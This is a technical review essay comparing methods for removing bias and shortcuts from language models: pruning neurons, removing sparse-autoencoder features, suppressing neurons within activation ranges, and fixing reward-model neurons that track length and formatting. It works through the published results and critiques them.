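Martra and colleagues scored neurons by how differently they respond to two groups. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". For each neuron they computed

score = average over pairs of |mean activation on one prompt − mean activation on the other|

They ranked all of each model's neurons together, and the final MLP layer had the highest average score in all 30 combinations of model, language and category. For religion in English, 159 of the top 200 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B were in that layer. But the score doesn't adjust for a neuron's usual activation, so it is biased towards layers where activations are generally large.

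The researchers then set all the weights of the top neurons to zero. The table gives BBQ's religion scores in percent, where positive numbers mean stereotyped answers.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, questions with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
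| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

Zeroing 20 neurons in the larger model reversed the bias on questions with enough information to answer them, from +3.84 to −1.67. In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons lowered the score on ambiguous questions, but zeroing 40 raised it above its original value.

Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in their score, which keeps the size of a neuron's response but drops its direction. The effect on the answer also depends on the neuron's outgoing vector. The table shows four hypothetical neurons. "Push" is how much one unit of activation raises the stereotyped answer's lead over the alternative. The last column multiplies the push by the difference in activation ("Muslim" minus "Christian").

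| Neuron | Activation, "Christian" | Activation, "Muslim" | Push | Unsigned score | Contribution to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | +0.2 | 2 | +0.4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −0.2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | −0.2 | 2 | +0.4 |

All four neurons have the same score, but A and D cause the bias, B reduces it and C has no effect. Pruning B alone would make the model more biased. If the top five neurons include several like A and the next 35 include many like B, pruning only the top five will reduce bias, but pruning all 40 will increase it.

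The researchers plan to add a sign by using prompts where they know in advance which version produces the biased response. The sign of the activation difference probably wouldn't be enough, since A and B in the table have the same difference but opposite effects. A score based on the answer, like the one Gamboa and colleagues use, would separate them. Martra and colleagues cite a 2026 study of BERT models by Voria and colleagues, whose score was based on the stereotyped answer. Zeroing the one to three neurons this score selected for each stereotype consistently made that answer less likely.

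The explanation is sound, but it rests on little data. BBQ has 1,200 religion questions in English, about 600 of each type. The reversal from +3.84 to −1.67 could come from about 17 answers switching from one group to the other. There is no comparison with random neurons, so it is hard to tell whether these 20 neurons were special. Zeroing the highest-scoring neuron for religion, which scored 32% above the next, hardly changed the smaller model's overall bias. The researchers infer that other neurons compensated, but the neuron may instead be like C.

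Some individual completions also became less hostile, while others became more hostile. After the researchers zeroed five race neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, the police officer in a completion about approaching a Black man threatened to search him instead of shooting him. In a story about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood, the same change introduced neighbours who "started to hate them".

The measured side effects were small. Across four cuts of 5 or 20 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, scores on five general tests stayed between 97.9% and 101.3% of their original values. The worst result in the larger model was a rise in perplexity from 9.54 to 9.78 after a cut of 20 race neurons. But Martra and colleagues didn't run these tests on the 20-neuron religion cut that reversed the bias. They also report BBQ accuracy only for intact models, so it's unclear whether that cut improved the answers.

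They attribute the small loss in performance partly to how few neurons they removed, at most 0.031% of those in the smaller model. But *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that editing just two "general neurons" can wipe out a model's capabilities, because changes in lower layers spread to neurons in higher layers.

### Neurons found in one situation and pruned for another

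Pruning can also fail to reduce bias outside the situation used to find the neurons. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer a seller for various products, changing only the seller's name. The model suggested lower prices for sellers with names associated with Black Americans. The researchers measured this gap as the difference in average price between Black- and white-associated names, divided by the standard deviation.

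The researchers scored units in the MLP and attention layers by multiplying activations by weights. They then pruned the units that ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but outside the top 35% for white-associated ones. This removed at least 5% of the units, a far larger share than in the studies that removed a few dozen or a few hundred neurons.

| Units pruned | Average price gap |
|---|---|
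| None | −0.59 |
| Those found with the same product | +0.07 |
| Those found with all the other products | −0.20 |
| Those found with services, activities and finance | −0.37 |

Pruning nearly eliminated the gap for the product used in the search, but removed only about 37% of it when the units were identified in other situations. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. Part of the difference may also arise because the second kind of pruning removed fewer units, since it was limited to those that every search had selected.

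Ma and colleagues also checked that the model remained useful after pruning. At least 98% of the pruned models' answers were prices within the range the intact model had given. This check catches absurd answers, but a model that picked prices at random from that range would also pass, with a price gap close to zero.

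## Neurons against other units: gender in an occupation classifier

Researchers who prune stereotype neurons choose them in many ways, but rarely test whether removing another kind of unit would work better. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for one shortcut in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

The researchers used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's job and gender. Their training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every training example right from gender alone. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained linear classifiers on the internal states of two language models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. On the test set, the Pythia classifier gave the right profession for 61.9% of the biographies, while its answer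 matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) for 87.4%.

Gender and profession are perfectly correlated in the training data, so no shortcut score computed on that data can distinguish a unit that detects women from one that detects nurses.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Marks and colleagues worked mainly with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites one of a model's internal vectors, x, as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

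x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, which researchers treat as a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is on the current text. The constant b is the same for all text, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training minimises

loss = |ε|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps most of the activations at zero, and λ sets its weight. For Pythia, the researchers trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers and on the running state. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input vector had entries. The reconstruction error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x.

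To remove a feature, they set its f to zero and keep everything else, including the error. The earlier example with three features in two units shows why this can do less damage than deleting a unit. Suppose the dictionary contains the three true directions. When only feature 3 is present, f₂ is already zero, so removing feature 2 changes nothing and the reading for feature 3 stays at 1, whereas deleting unit 2 lowered it to 0.25.

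The separation is imperfect. When features 2 and 3 appear together, they partly cancel each other, so an SAE that measures activations by dot products measures each at only half its true value. Removing feature 2 then raises the measured activation of feature 3 from 0.5 to 0.75, which is still below its true value of 1.

Unlike pruning, removing an SAE feature also requires running the SAE alongside the model, because the amount to subtract depends on the text.

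### Scoring features, then judging them

Marks and colleagues call their procedure SHIFT. They first estimate how much the classifier's loss would rise if a feature were absent:

effect = log P(right label) − log P(right label with f = 0)

If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and removing a feature lowers that to 0.6, the effect is about 0.41 (using natural logarithms). The researchers approximate this effect using integrated gradients with ten steps, sum it over the tokens in each biography, and average the sums across biographies. This left 67 influential features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

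A person then looks at the text that activates each feature most and the words the feature makes more likely, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the job. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set these features to zero and finally retrained the linear classifier on the original training data.

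The score therefore shows what the classifier uses, and a person then decides which of those things count as shortcuts. Ali and colleagues also started without knowing the shortcut, but they used accuracy on ten labelled examples to decide what counted as one. That wouldn't work here, because the classifier is almost always right on examples like those it was trained on.

### The comparison with neurons

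The researchers planned to apply the same procedure to neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Instead, they made a comparison that needs no interpretation. They used the gender labels in balanced data to pick the 55 neurons in Pythia and the 43 in Gemma that contributed most to predicting gender, and replaced each neuron's activation with its mean. They also used those labels to pick the same number of SAE features for each model.

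The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. A classifier that ignores gender would match it 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
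| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 53.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

The neuron search had a large advantage because it used labeled biographies that broke the link between gender and profession, while the person judging features saw none of these. The neurons still did much worse. Replacing activations with their means also tends to be less disruptive than zeroing them, but zero is a normal value for an SAE feature.

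The comparison disadvantaged the neurons in one respect, because the researchers report retraining only after cutting the human-chosen features. The fair comparison uses the row before retraining, which reduces the human-chosen features' lead in Gemma from 29.9 points to 10.9.

We can learn more by splitting the test set into biographies that fit the training pattern and biographies that break it. The two halves are equally large. In the first, a right answer also matches gender, and in the second, a right answer never does. So

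accuracy where the pattern holds = profession + gender − 50

accuracy where it breaks = profession − gender + 50

| Classifier | Pythia, holds | Pythia, breaks | Gemma, holds | Gemma, breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3 | 24.5 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| The same, then retrained | 95.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 98.7 | 52.3 | 99.4 | 30.8 |

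Removing the features from Gemma made the classifier misclassify more than a fifth of the biographies it used to get right. Some of that loss is unavoidable because gender was helping on these biographies, but a classifier trained on balanced data still gets 95.6% of them right. Removing the features must therefore also have disturbed the profession signal or how the classifier uses it.

Retraining fixed this without any new labels. It also tested whether the classifier could easily recover gender from what remained after the cut. Using gender still helps on the training data, so retraining would have brought the shortcut back if the classifier could easily do this, but gender matches stayed at 52%.

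### What the gap shows about neurons

Marks and colleagues say the neurons failed because the ones that contribute most to gender also help identify the profession. The Gemma results fit this explanation. Replacing those neurons made the classifier slightly worse where the pattern breaks and lowered its accuracy on the worst of the four groups from 18.2% to 5.6%. The replacement apparently removed more information about professions than about gender.

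Pruning the chosen neurons in Pythia helped, but not enough. Accuracy more than doubled on examples that break the pattern, and worst-group accuracy rose from 24.4% to 41.5%. The improvement may have been limited because the neurons were polysemantic, or because gender was spread over many more than 55 of them.

The same paper gives some reason to suspect the second. In a separate test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. For Gemma, the figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. The researchers caution against comparing these counts directly, because the feature counts include error terms, which carry much more information than a neuron. Removing 55 features and removing 55 neurons are therefore not equally large cuts. Removing more neurons might have removed more of the gender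 signal, perhaps while also damaging the profession signal more, but the researchers report results for only one size.

They also use "neuron" differently from most pruning studies, to mean any single entry of a model's internal vectors, such as the output of an MLP layer, and not necessarily a hidden unit with its own activation function. Each hidden unit writes to many entries of the output, so deleting one entry removes only a small part of each unit's contribution. The experiment is good evidence against cutting individual entries, but it doesn't directly test the neurons that Ali and colleagues or Dai and colleagues cut.

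### A shortcut made of pronouns

A reply on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this shortcut is too simple to be a good test. Its evidence comes from Pythia, where 10 of the 55 features belong to the SAE directly after the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before any attention or MLP layer. Removing only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy on professions, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, and accuracy for the worst group was much lower, at 58.5% compared with 72.3%.

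The post's simplest alternative uses no SAE. It deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies and trains a classifier on an early layer. This gave 93.7%, slightly better than the full procedure with retraining. On the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%.

The reply doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and the comparison in the table still holds. If anything, the result on pronouns makes the neurons look worse, because they failed on an easy shortcut. But it also shows that the experiment provides little evidence about shortcuts that depend on meaning rather than on particular words.

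It also points to a limit on pruning MLP neurons. The vector for "she" enters the running state at the start, and each layer adds to that state without erasing it. The Pythia classifier averages the state over all the tokens, so it can use the pronouns directly. Deleting every MLP neuron would leave the pronoun vectors in place.

### Imperfect dictionaries

One problem with SAEs is that their dictionaries miss some features, which stay in the error term, where nobody can judge them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography test with SAEs specialised for rarer concepts, which captured some of what the general SAE had left in its error. Before retraining, accuracy on the worst group rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, the two kinds of SAE gave nearly equal results.

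Larger dictionaries can also split a feature into several narrower ones, or absorb one feature into another. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains absorption with pigs and mammals. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with a feature for each would activate both on every pig. Because training penalises active features, the SAE may instead learn "pig" and "mammal except pig".

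The same thing could happen with a shortcut. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for women, but the feature for "actress" has absorbed the gender information for actresses. Removing the "women" feature would leave gender in the model's representations of actresses' biographies, and removing the "actress" feature as well would discard information about the job. Removing a feature can therefore do harm for much the same reason as removing a polysemantic neuron, because both can combine the shortcut with useful information.

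SAEBench turns the biography test into an automatic score, called spurious correlation removal. It covers four pairs of professions, such as surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of product categories in which the sentiment of the review is the misleading signal. A second classifier trained to predict the misleading signal replaces the human judge, and the benchmark removes the features that matter most to it. The score is

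(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on the intended label − original accuracy)

where 1 means that the removal recovers all the lost accuracy and 0 means that it recovers none. Applied to the results of Marks and colleagues, the formula gives 0.86 for the human-chosen features in Pythia and 0.44 for the neurons. In Gemma, it gives 0.30 and −0.10.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. For most designs, larger dictionaries scored worse, even though they reconstructed the model's activations better. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy. The researchers suspect that splitting causes the decline in the other designs.

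A later paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on the score. Chanin built artificial data from known features, which made it possible to construct a perfect dictionary. When the test removed ten features, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary. When it removed 500, better dictionaries tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary stores the misleading signal in a single feature, so removing any others can only do harm.

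Chanin recommends avoiding the score, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still used it in November 2026. The finding about larger dictionaries has some independent support, because absorption, which SAEBench measures separately, also got worse as dictionaries grew for nearly every design.

Other results cast doubt on the value of SAEs more generally. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary classifiers built on the model's activations, including when labels were scarce or noisy. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on several tests, including a test of editing a model's behaviour. In the biography experiment, however, removing random features from a trained dictionary had no effect, so the choice of features clearly mattered.

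*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selects features by fitting sparse linear models. It matches SHIFT on the biography test with fewer features and much less computing time.

### Hidden units as an alternative

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by testing the wrong ones. They repeated the verb-agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B with both the outputs of MLP layers and the activations of the hidden units. For each, they looked for circuits, the smallest sets of units that reproduce the behaviour. The circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs.

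The difference follows from how an MLP layer works. Each hidden unit has its own activation function, which favors computations that align with single units. Each entry of the output is just a weighted sum of all the hidden units in the layer, with no activation function of its own.

With integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden units still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. The researchers eliminated this difference by using another attribution method, RelP, which holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed at their values for the current input. RelP computes one gradient, compared with the ten they used for integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing those neurons' activations with their means removed almost all of that preference.

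This is encouraging for pruning, because it suggests that neurons can be a compact target if researchers choose them well. But removing even a small circuit could damage other abilities. The test measures whether 200 neurons are enough for verb agreement, not whether they do anything else, so the result would be the same if all 200 were polysemantic. Marks and colleagues' biography test does measure a competing use, and repeating it with hidden units would be the most direct way to settle the question.

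Another approach is to train a model whose neurons are less entangled. In the 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers forced most of a model's weights to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned everything the task didn't need, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them.

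In this case the loss comes earlier, because sparser weights make a model less capable as well as easier to interpret. In their Alignment Forum post on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers say their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size. They also report preliminary work on using sparse models to explain an ordinary one, which would be more useful for repairing an existing model.

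### Shortcuts in attention heads

Sometimes the best place to intervene is outside the MLP layers. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but the model learned to rely on them. It correctly classified 84.1% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54.3% when the actor's name from the negative training reviews replaced those.

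The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that traces an effect along a chosen route, to find out how the name affects the answer. They swapped in activations from the same review with a neutral name and measured the change in the gap between the two labels. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effects, especially one in layer 11. No MLP layer had a significant direct effect.

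MLP layers, especially the first, affected the answer indirectly. The researchers conclude that early MLP layers add information about the actor to the state at the name's position, and that later attention heads use it to push the answer towards a label. When they transferred only this route from a run with the "negative" actor to a run with a neutral name, it reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones, so the rest of the shortcut must take other routes.

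Pruning MLP neurons could interrupt this process only at the early stage, where the model retrieves information about a person. Other tasks probably need that information too. Eshuijs and colleagues instead switched off the heads that responded to the names. They report that this greatly reduced the shortcut with little effect on the rest of the classification.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a similar division in models not trained on a planted shortcut. Models often continue a prompt such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The researchers tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without. The models preferred the right answer in 92–97% of the prompts without a negation, but only 45–58% of those with one.

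In at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right answer, though often not far enough. The researchers traced the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. From a chosen layer onwards, they blocked this attention by letting each token attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no information. They also tried reading the answer from an earlier layer, which skips both the attention and the MLPs in later layers.

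The table shows how many percentage points each change added to accuracy on the prompts with a negation.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Gain from blocking later attention | Gain from skipping later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 45.2% | 20.7 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 17.3 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 7.8 | 1.8 |

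Each gain was measured on the same prompts used to choose the best layer, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The best layer for blocking attention was always in the second half of the model. Blocking attention alone beat skipping whole layers in all six models, which suggests that the later MLP layers helped on these prompts and that pruning their neurons could have made the errors worse.

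## Removing less: better scores, activation ranges and adjustable suppression

Most of the methods so far score a neuron only on text where the shortcut appears, then remove it for all text. To reduce side effects, researchers can measure a neuron's other uses before choosing what to cut, or suppress the neuron only on some inputs. One recent method strengthens helpful neurons instead of silencing any.

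### Counting a neuron's other uses

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, divide a neuron's importance on the data a model should forget by its importance on the data it should retain:

score = I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε)

I is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The forget data might be prompts where a model wrongly copies a label, and the retain data ordinary text.

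| Neuron | Activation on copying prompts | Activation on ordinary text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 |

Ranking neurons only by their activity on the copying prompts would put A first for pruning. The ratio puts B first because A is almost as active on ordinary text. Pruning A would therefore probably do more harm.

The ratio also has weaknesses. A neuron with activations of 0.01 and 0.001 scores 10, although removing it would change almost nothing. Setting ε to 0.05 would lower its score to 0.2 and neuron B's only to 4.8. Rare uses are a harder problem because averaging can hide them. If a neuron's activation is 5 on one retain token in a thousand and zero on the rest, its average is only 0.005, so it looks safe to cut even if that use matters. The root mean square, which the researchers also tried, is 0.16, which makes the neuron less likely to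 be cut. Like the score that Martra and colleagues used, none of these measures includes the outgoing vector.

Pochinkov and Schoots used the score to remove coding ability while preserving performance on the Pile, a large mixed-text dataset from which they had filtered out most of the code. They pruned 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because other neurons can take over from those already removed. They zeroed the neurons' biases as well as their weights.

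In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by 35% when accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 5%, and by 80% when accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 20% (all relative and approximate). By the time perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on the Pile had doubled. The neurons are clearly specialised to some degree, but a doubling of perplexity is a large side effect. Python was also harder to separate from other code than code was from the Pile. This suggests that shortcuts may be hard to remove selectively, because they often appear in the same kind of text as the legitimate task.

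Some models were easier to prune selectively than others. The largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on the Pile was 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia, unlike OPT, was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, and Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. But the models also differ in other ways, such as their training data.

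Pruning did much less damage when the researchers targeted toxic language. In Llama-2-7B, they cut 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. The share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to 0.0%, perplexity rose from 7.90 to 7.94, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. Each test generated 1,000 comments, so only about 15 were toxic before pruning. The MMLU score was also not far above guessing, so there was little room for it to fall.

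The method takes little compute because it needs activations but not gradients, and the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. The harder requirement is a pair of datasets that separate the unwanted behaviour from everything worth keeping. For copying, the retain data should include prompts where copying is correct. If neurons are equally active in both sets, their ratio is about 1, and the method will tend to leave both them and the shortcut in place.

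### Suppressing a neuron only within a range

A neuron with two uses may take different values for each. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, try to suppress one use and leave the other alone. They run the model on labelled examples of an unwanted concept, such as news stories about sport, and record each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation s. They then set the neuron to zero only when its value x lies in the band

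μ − 2.5s ≤ x ≤ μ + 2.5s

If a neuron's values for the concept follow a bell curve, about 98.8% of them fall within this band. For example, if its values on sport stories have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the band runs from 1 to 3. A value of 2.2 is set to 0, while a value of 4.1 on a business story is unchanged.

In the earlier example with three features in two units, unit 2 is at 0.87 when feature 2 is at full strength and at −0.87 when feature 3 is. Deleting unit 2 made the network confuse the two features, but suppressing it only when its activation is near 0.87 leaves feature 3 intact. This doesn't work for unit 1, which is at −0.5 for both features.

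Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean an entry of the running state near the end of the model, not a hidden unit of an MLP layer. For each category, they suppressed the 50% of entries with the largest average absolute values in GPT-2, and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the category they wanted to erase and on the others. DBPedia sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

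| Model and data | Target, whole neuron | Target, band only | Others, whole neuron | Others, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

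Using bands reduced the harm to other categories in every row, with nearly the same effect on the target. Little harm remained in GPT-2, although on news the model's confidence in the other categories fell more with bands (22.3 points) than without them (16.3). Llama still lost between 48 and 66 points on categories the researchers wanted to keep.

The effect on general text was smaller. The table gives Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia and its accuracy on MMLU.

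| Suppressed categories | Perplexity, whole neuron | Perplexity, band only | MMLU, whole neuron | MMLU, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 7.01 | 53% | 53% |
| News | 12.76 | 8.02 | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Emotions | 11.63 | 8.06 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| DBPedia | 12.23 | 7.90 | 50.7% | 53.5% |

Perplexity still rose by 13–15% with bands, slightly more than in Llama3-8B after Ali and colleagues pruned its copying neurons. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to whole-neuron suppression, because both methods used the same share of neurons and Llama's accuracy on the target category was already close to zero. Suppressing fewer whole neurons might have lowered accuracy on the target nearly as much, with less harm elsewhere.

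Bands work badly when they overlap. Suppose two concepts have equal standard deviations and their means are d standard deviations apart. The share of the second concept's values that fall in the first one's band is

Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. This gives 93% for d = 1, 50% for d = 2.5 and 7% for d = 4. The means must therefore be about four standard deviations apart before the band spares most of the second concept.

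The overlap in Llama seems substantial, although Haider and colleagues describe it as limited. When they compared pairs of emotions on individual neurons, 4% of the comparisons had an overlap below 25%, and 42% had an overlap above 75%. For news, the figures were 18% and 28%. They acknowledge that the method can't completely separate the concepts.

Narrowing the band helps only up to a point. On news in GPT-2, widening the band increased the damage to the target until the band reached 2.4 standard deviations on each side, and accuracy on other categories began to fall beyond 2.7. The chosen value of 2.5 falls in this small range, which may differ for other models.

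Zeroing within a band also creates a sudden jump. With a band from 1 to 3, a value of 2.99 becomes 0 and a value of 3.01 stays at 3.01. The researchers' "adaptive dampening" makes the jump smaller:

new value = x × 0.5 × |x − μ| / (2.5s)

This still sets the value to zero at the mean but only halves it at the edge of the band. On DBPedia, it raised Llama's perplexity by between 0.41 and 0.61, while zeroing within the band raised it by 0.90. Losses on the other categories were mostly below 30 points.

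The method needs labelled examples of each concept and has to check every selected neuron while the model runs. Unlike pruning, it can't be done by zeroing weights, because the same weights have to work normally outside the band. Haider and colleagues also haven't shown that it can remove a shortcut. They target kinds of text, such as sport or business, whereas a neuron that copies a wrong label may have the same activation when it correctly copies a name.

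### Fixing neurons that track length and formatting

Reward models grade a language model's answers during training, and they tend to give higher scores to answers that look good. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with a question about why leaves change colour. The reward model FsfairX scored a long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a short, correct one. After the intervention, it scored the correct answer higher.

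They target five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they compute Spearman's rank correlation between the amount of the feature and each neuron's activation at the last token, over 500 examples. They select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. Their "neurons" include units in attention layers, and most of those that track length are in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens the model attends to.

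When the model compares two answers, x₁ and x₂, it normally uses the difference between their rewards. The intervention fixes the selected neurons at their median values, m*, for both answers:

preference = r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

Suppose one of these neurons has an activation of 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, and each unit adds 0.2 to the reward. The neuron then gives the long answer a lead of 0.6. Fixing both activations at 2 removes that lead. Fixing activations at their medians worked better than setting them to zero, as we would expect if zero is an unusual value for many of these neurons.

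The researchers chose k separately for each feature by trying 100 combinations on the same 500 examples. They selected about 21,500 neurons (1.7% of the total) in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 1,900 (0.085%) in the larger FsfairX.

The direct effects were tiny. On RewardBench, where reward models choose the better of two answers, overall accuracy rose from 88.96% to 89.13% in GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% in FsfairX. When the better answer was the shorter one, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.93% to 78.02%. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character raised FsfairX's accuracy on those pairs to 85.12% and its overall accuracy to 89.67%, but lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points when the better answer was longer.

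Shinoda and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and trained two language models on these preferences. The table compares the results with and without the intervention. Win rates are percentages against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with the same model as judge. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10.

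| Language model and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | With length penalty | Win rate | With length penalty | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 37.5 → 41.9 | 44.5 | 47.5 → 50.1 | 40.2 | 7.45 → 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.8 → 39.5 | 44.0 | 49.7 → 51.2 | 46.9 | 7.64 → 7.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 58.8 → 59.2 | 61.5 | 57.2 → 56.6 | 50.0 | 8.01 → 7.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.3 → 57.8 | 61.0 | 58.6 → 60.5 | 54.6 | 8.07 → 8.15 |

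The intervention raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases. In the third row, the ordinary win rate and the MT-Bench score both fell, although the paper describes the improvements as free of trade-offs. The length penalty did better on the length-controlled measure every time and worse on the ordinary win rate, which partly rewards length.

It's also unclear why the intervention improved training with FsfairX. FsfairX's preference for the longer answer rose from 63.2% to 63.4% of cases, and its preference for bold text also rose slightly, so the language models trained with it may have improved for some reason other than reduced bias. In GRM, where the intervention covered many more neurons, the preference for longer answers fell from 54.9% to 51.7% and the preference for exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%.

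The ablation raises similar doubts. The researchers left out one feature at a time and retrained Llama with FsfairX.

| Features covered | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.78 | 49.74 | 7.64 |
| All five | 39.49 | 51.19 | 7.62 |
| All but length | 37.10 | 49.83 | 7.81 |
| All but paragraphs | 38.20 | 50.89 | 7.53 |
| All but shared words | 40.02 | 50.24 | 7.54 |
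| All but exclamation marks | 37.06 | 50.21 | 7.56 |
| All but bold text | 38.38 | 50.06 | 7.29 |

Covering all five groups gives the best win rate and the second-best length-controlled win rate. But leaving out exclamation marks, which account for only 100 neurons, lowers the length-controlled rate below its level with no intervention. Either the groups interact strongly or differences of a point or two are mostly noise. Repeated training runs and a comparison with random neurons would help show which.

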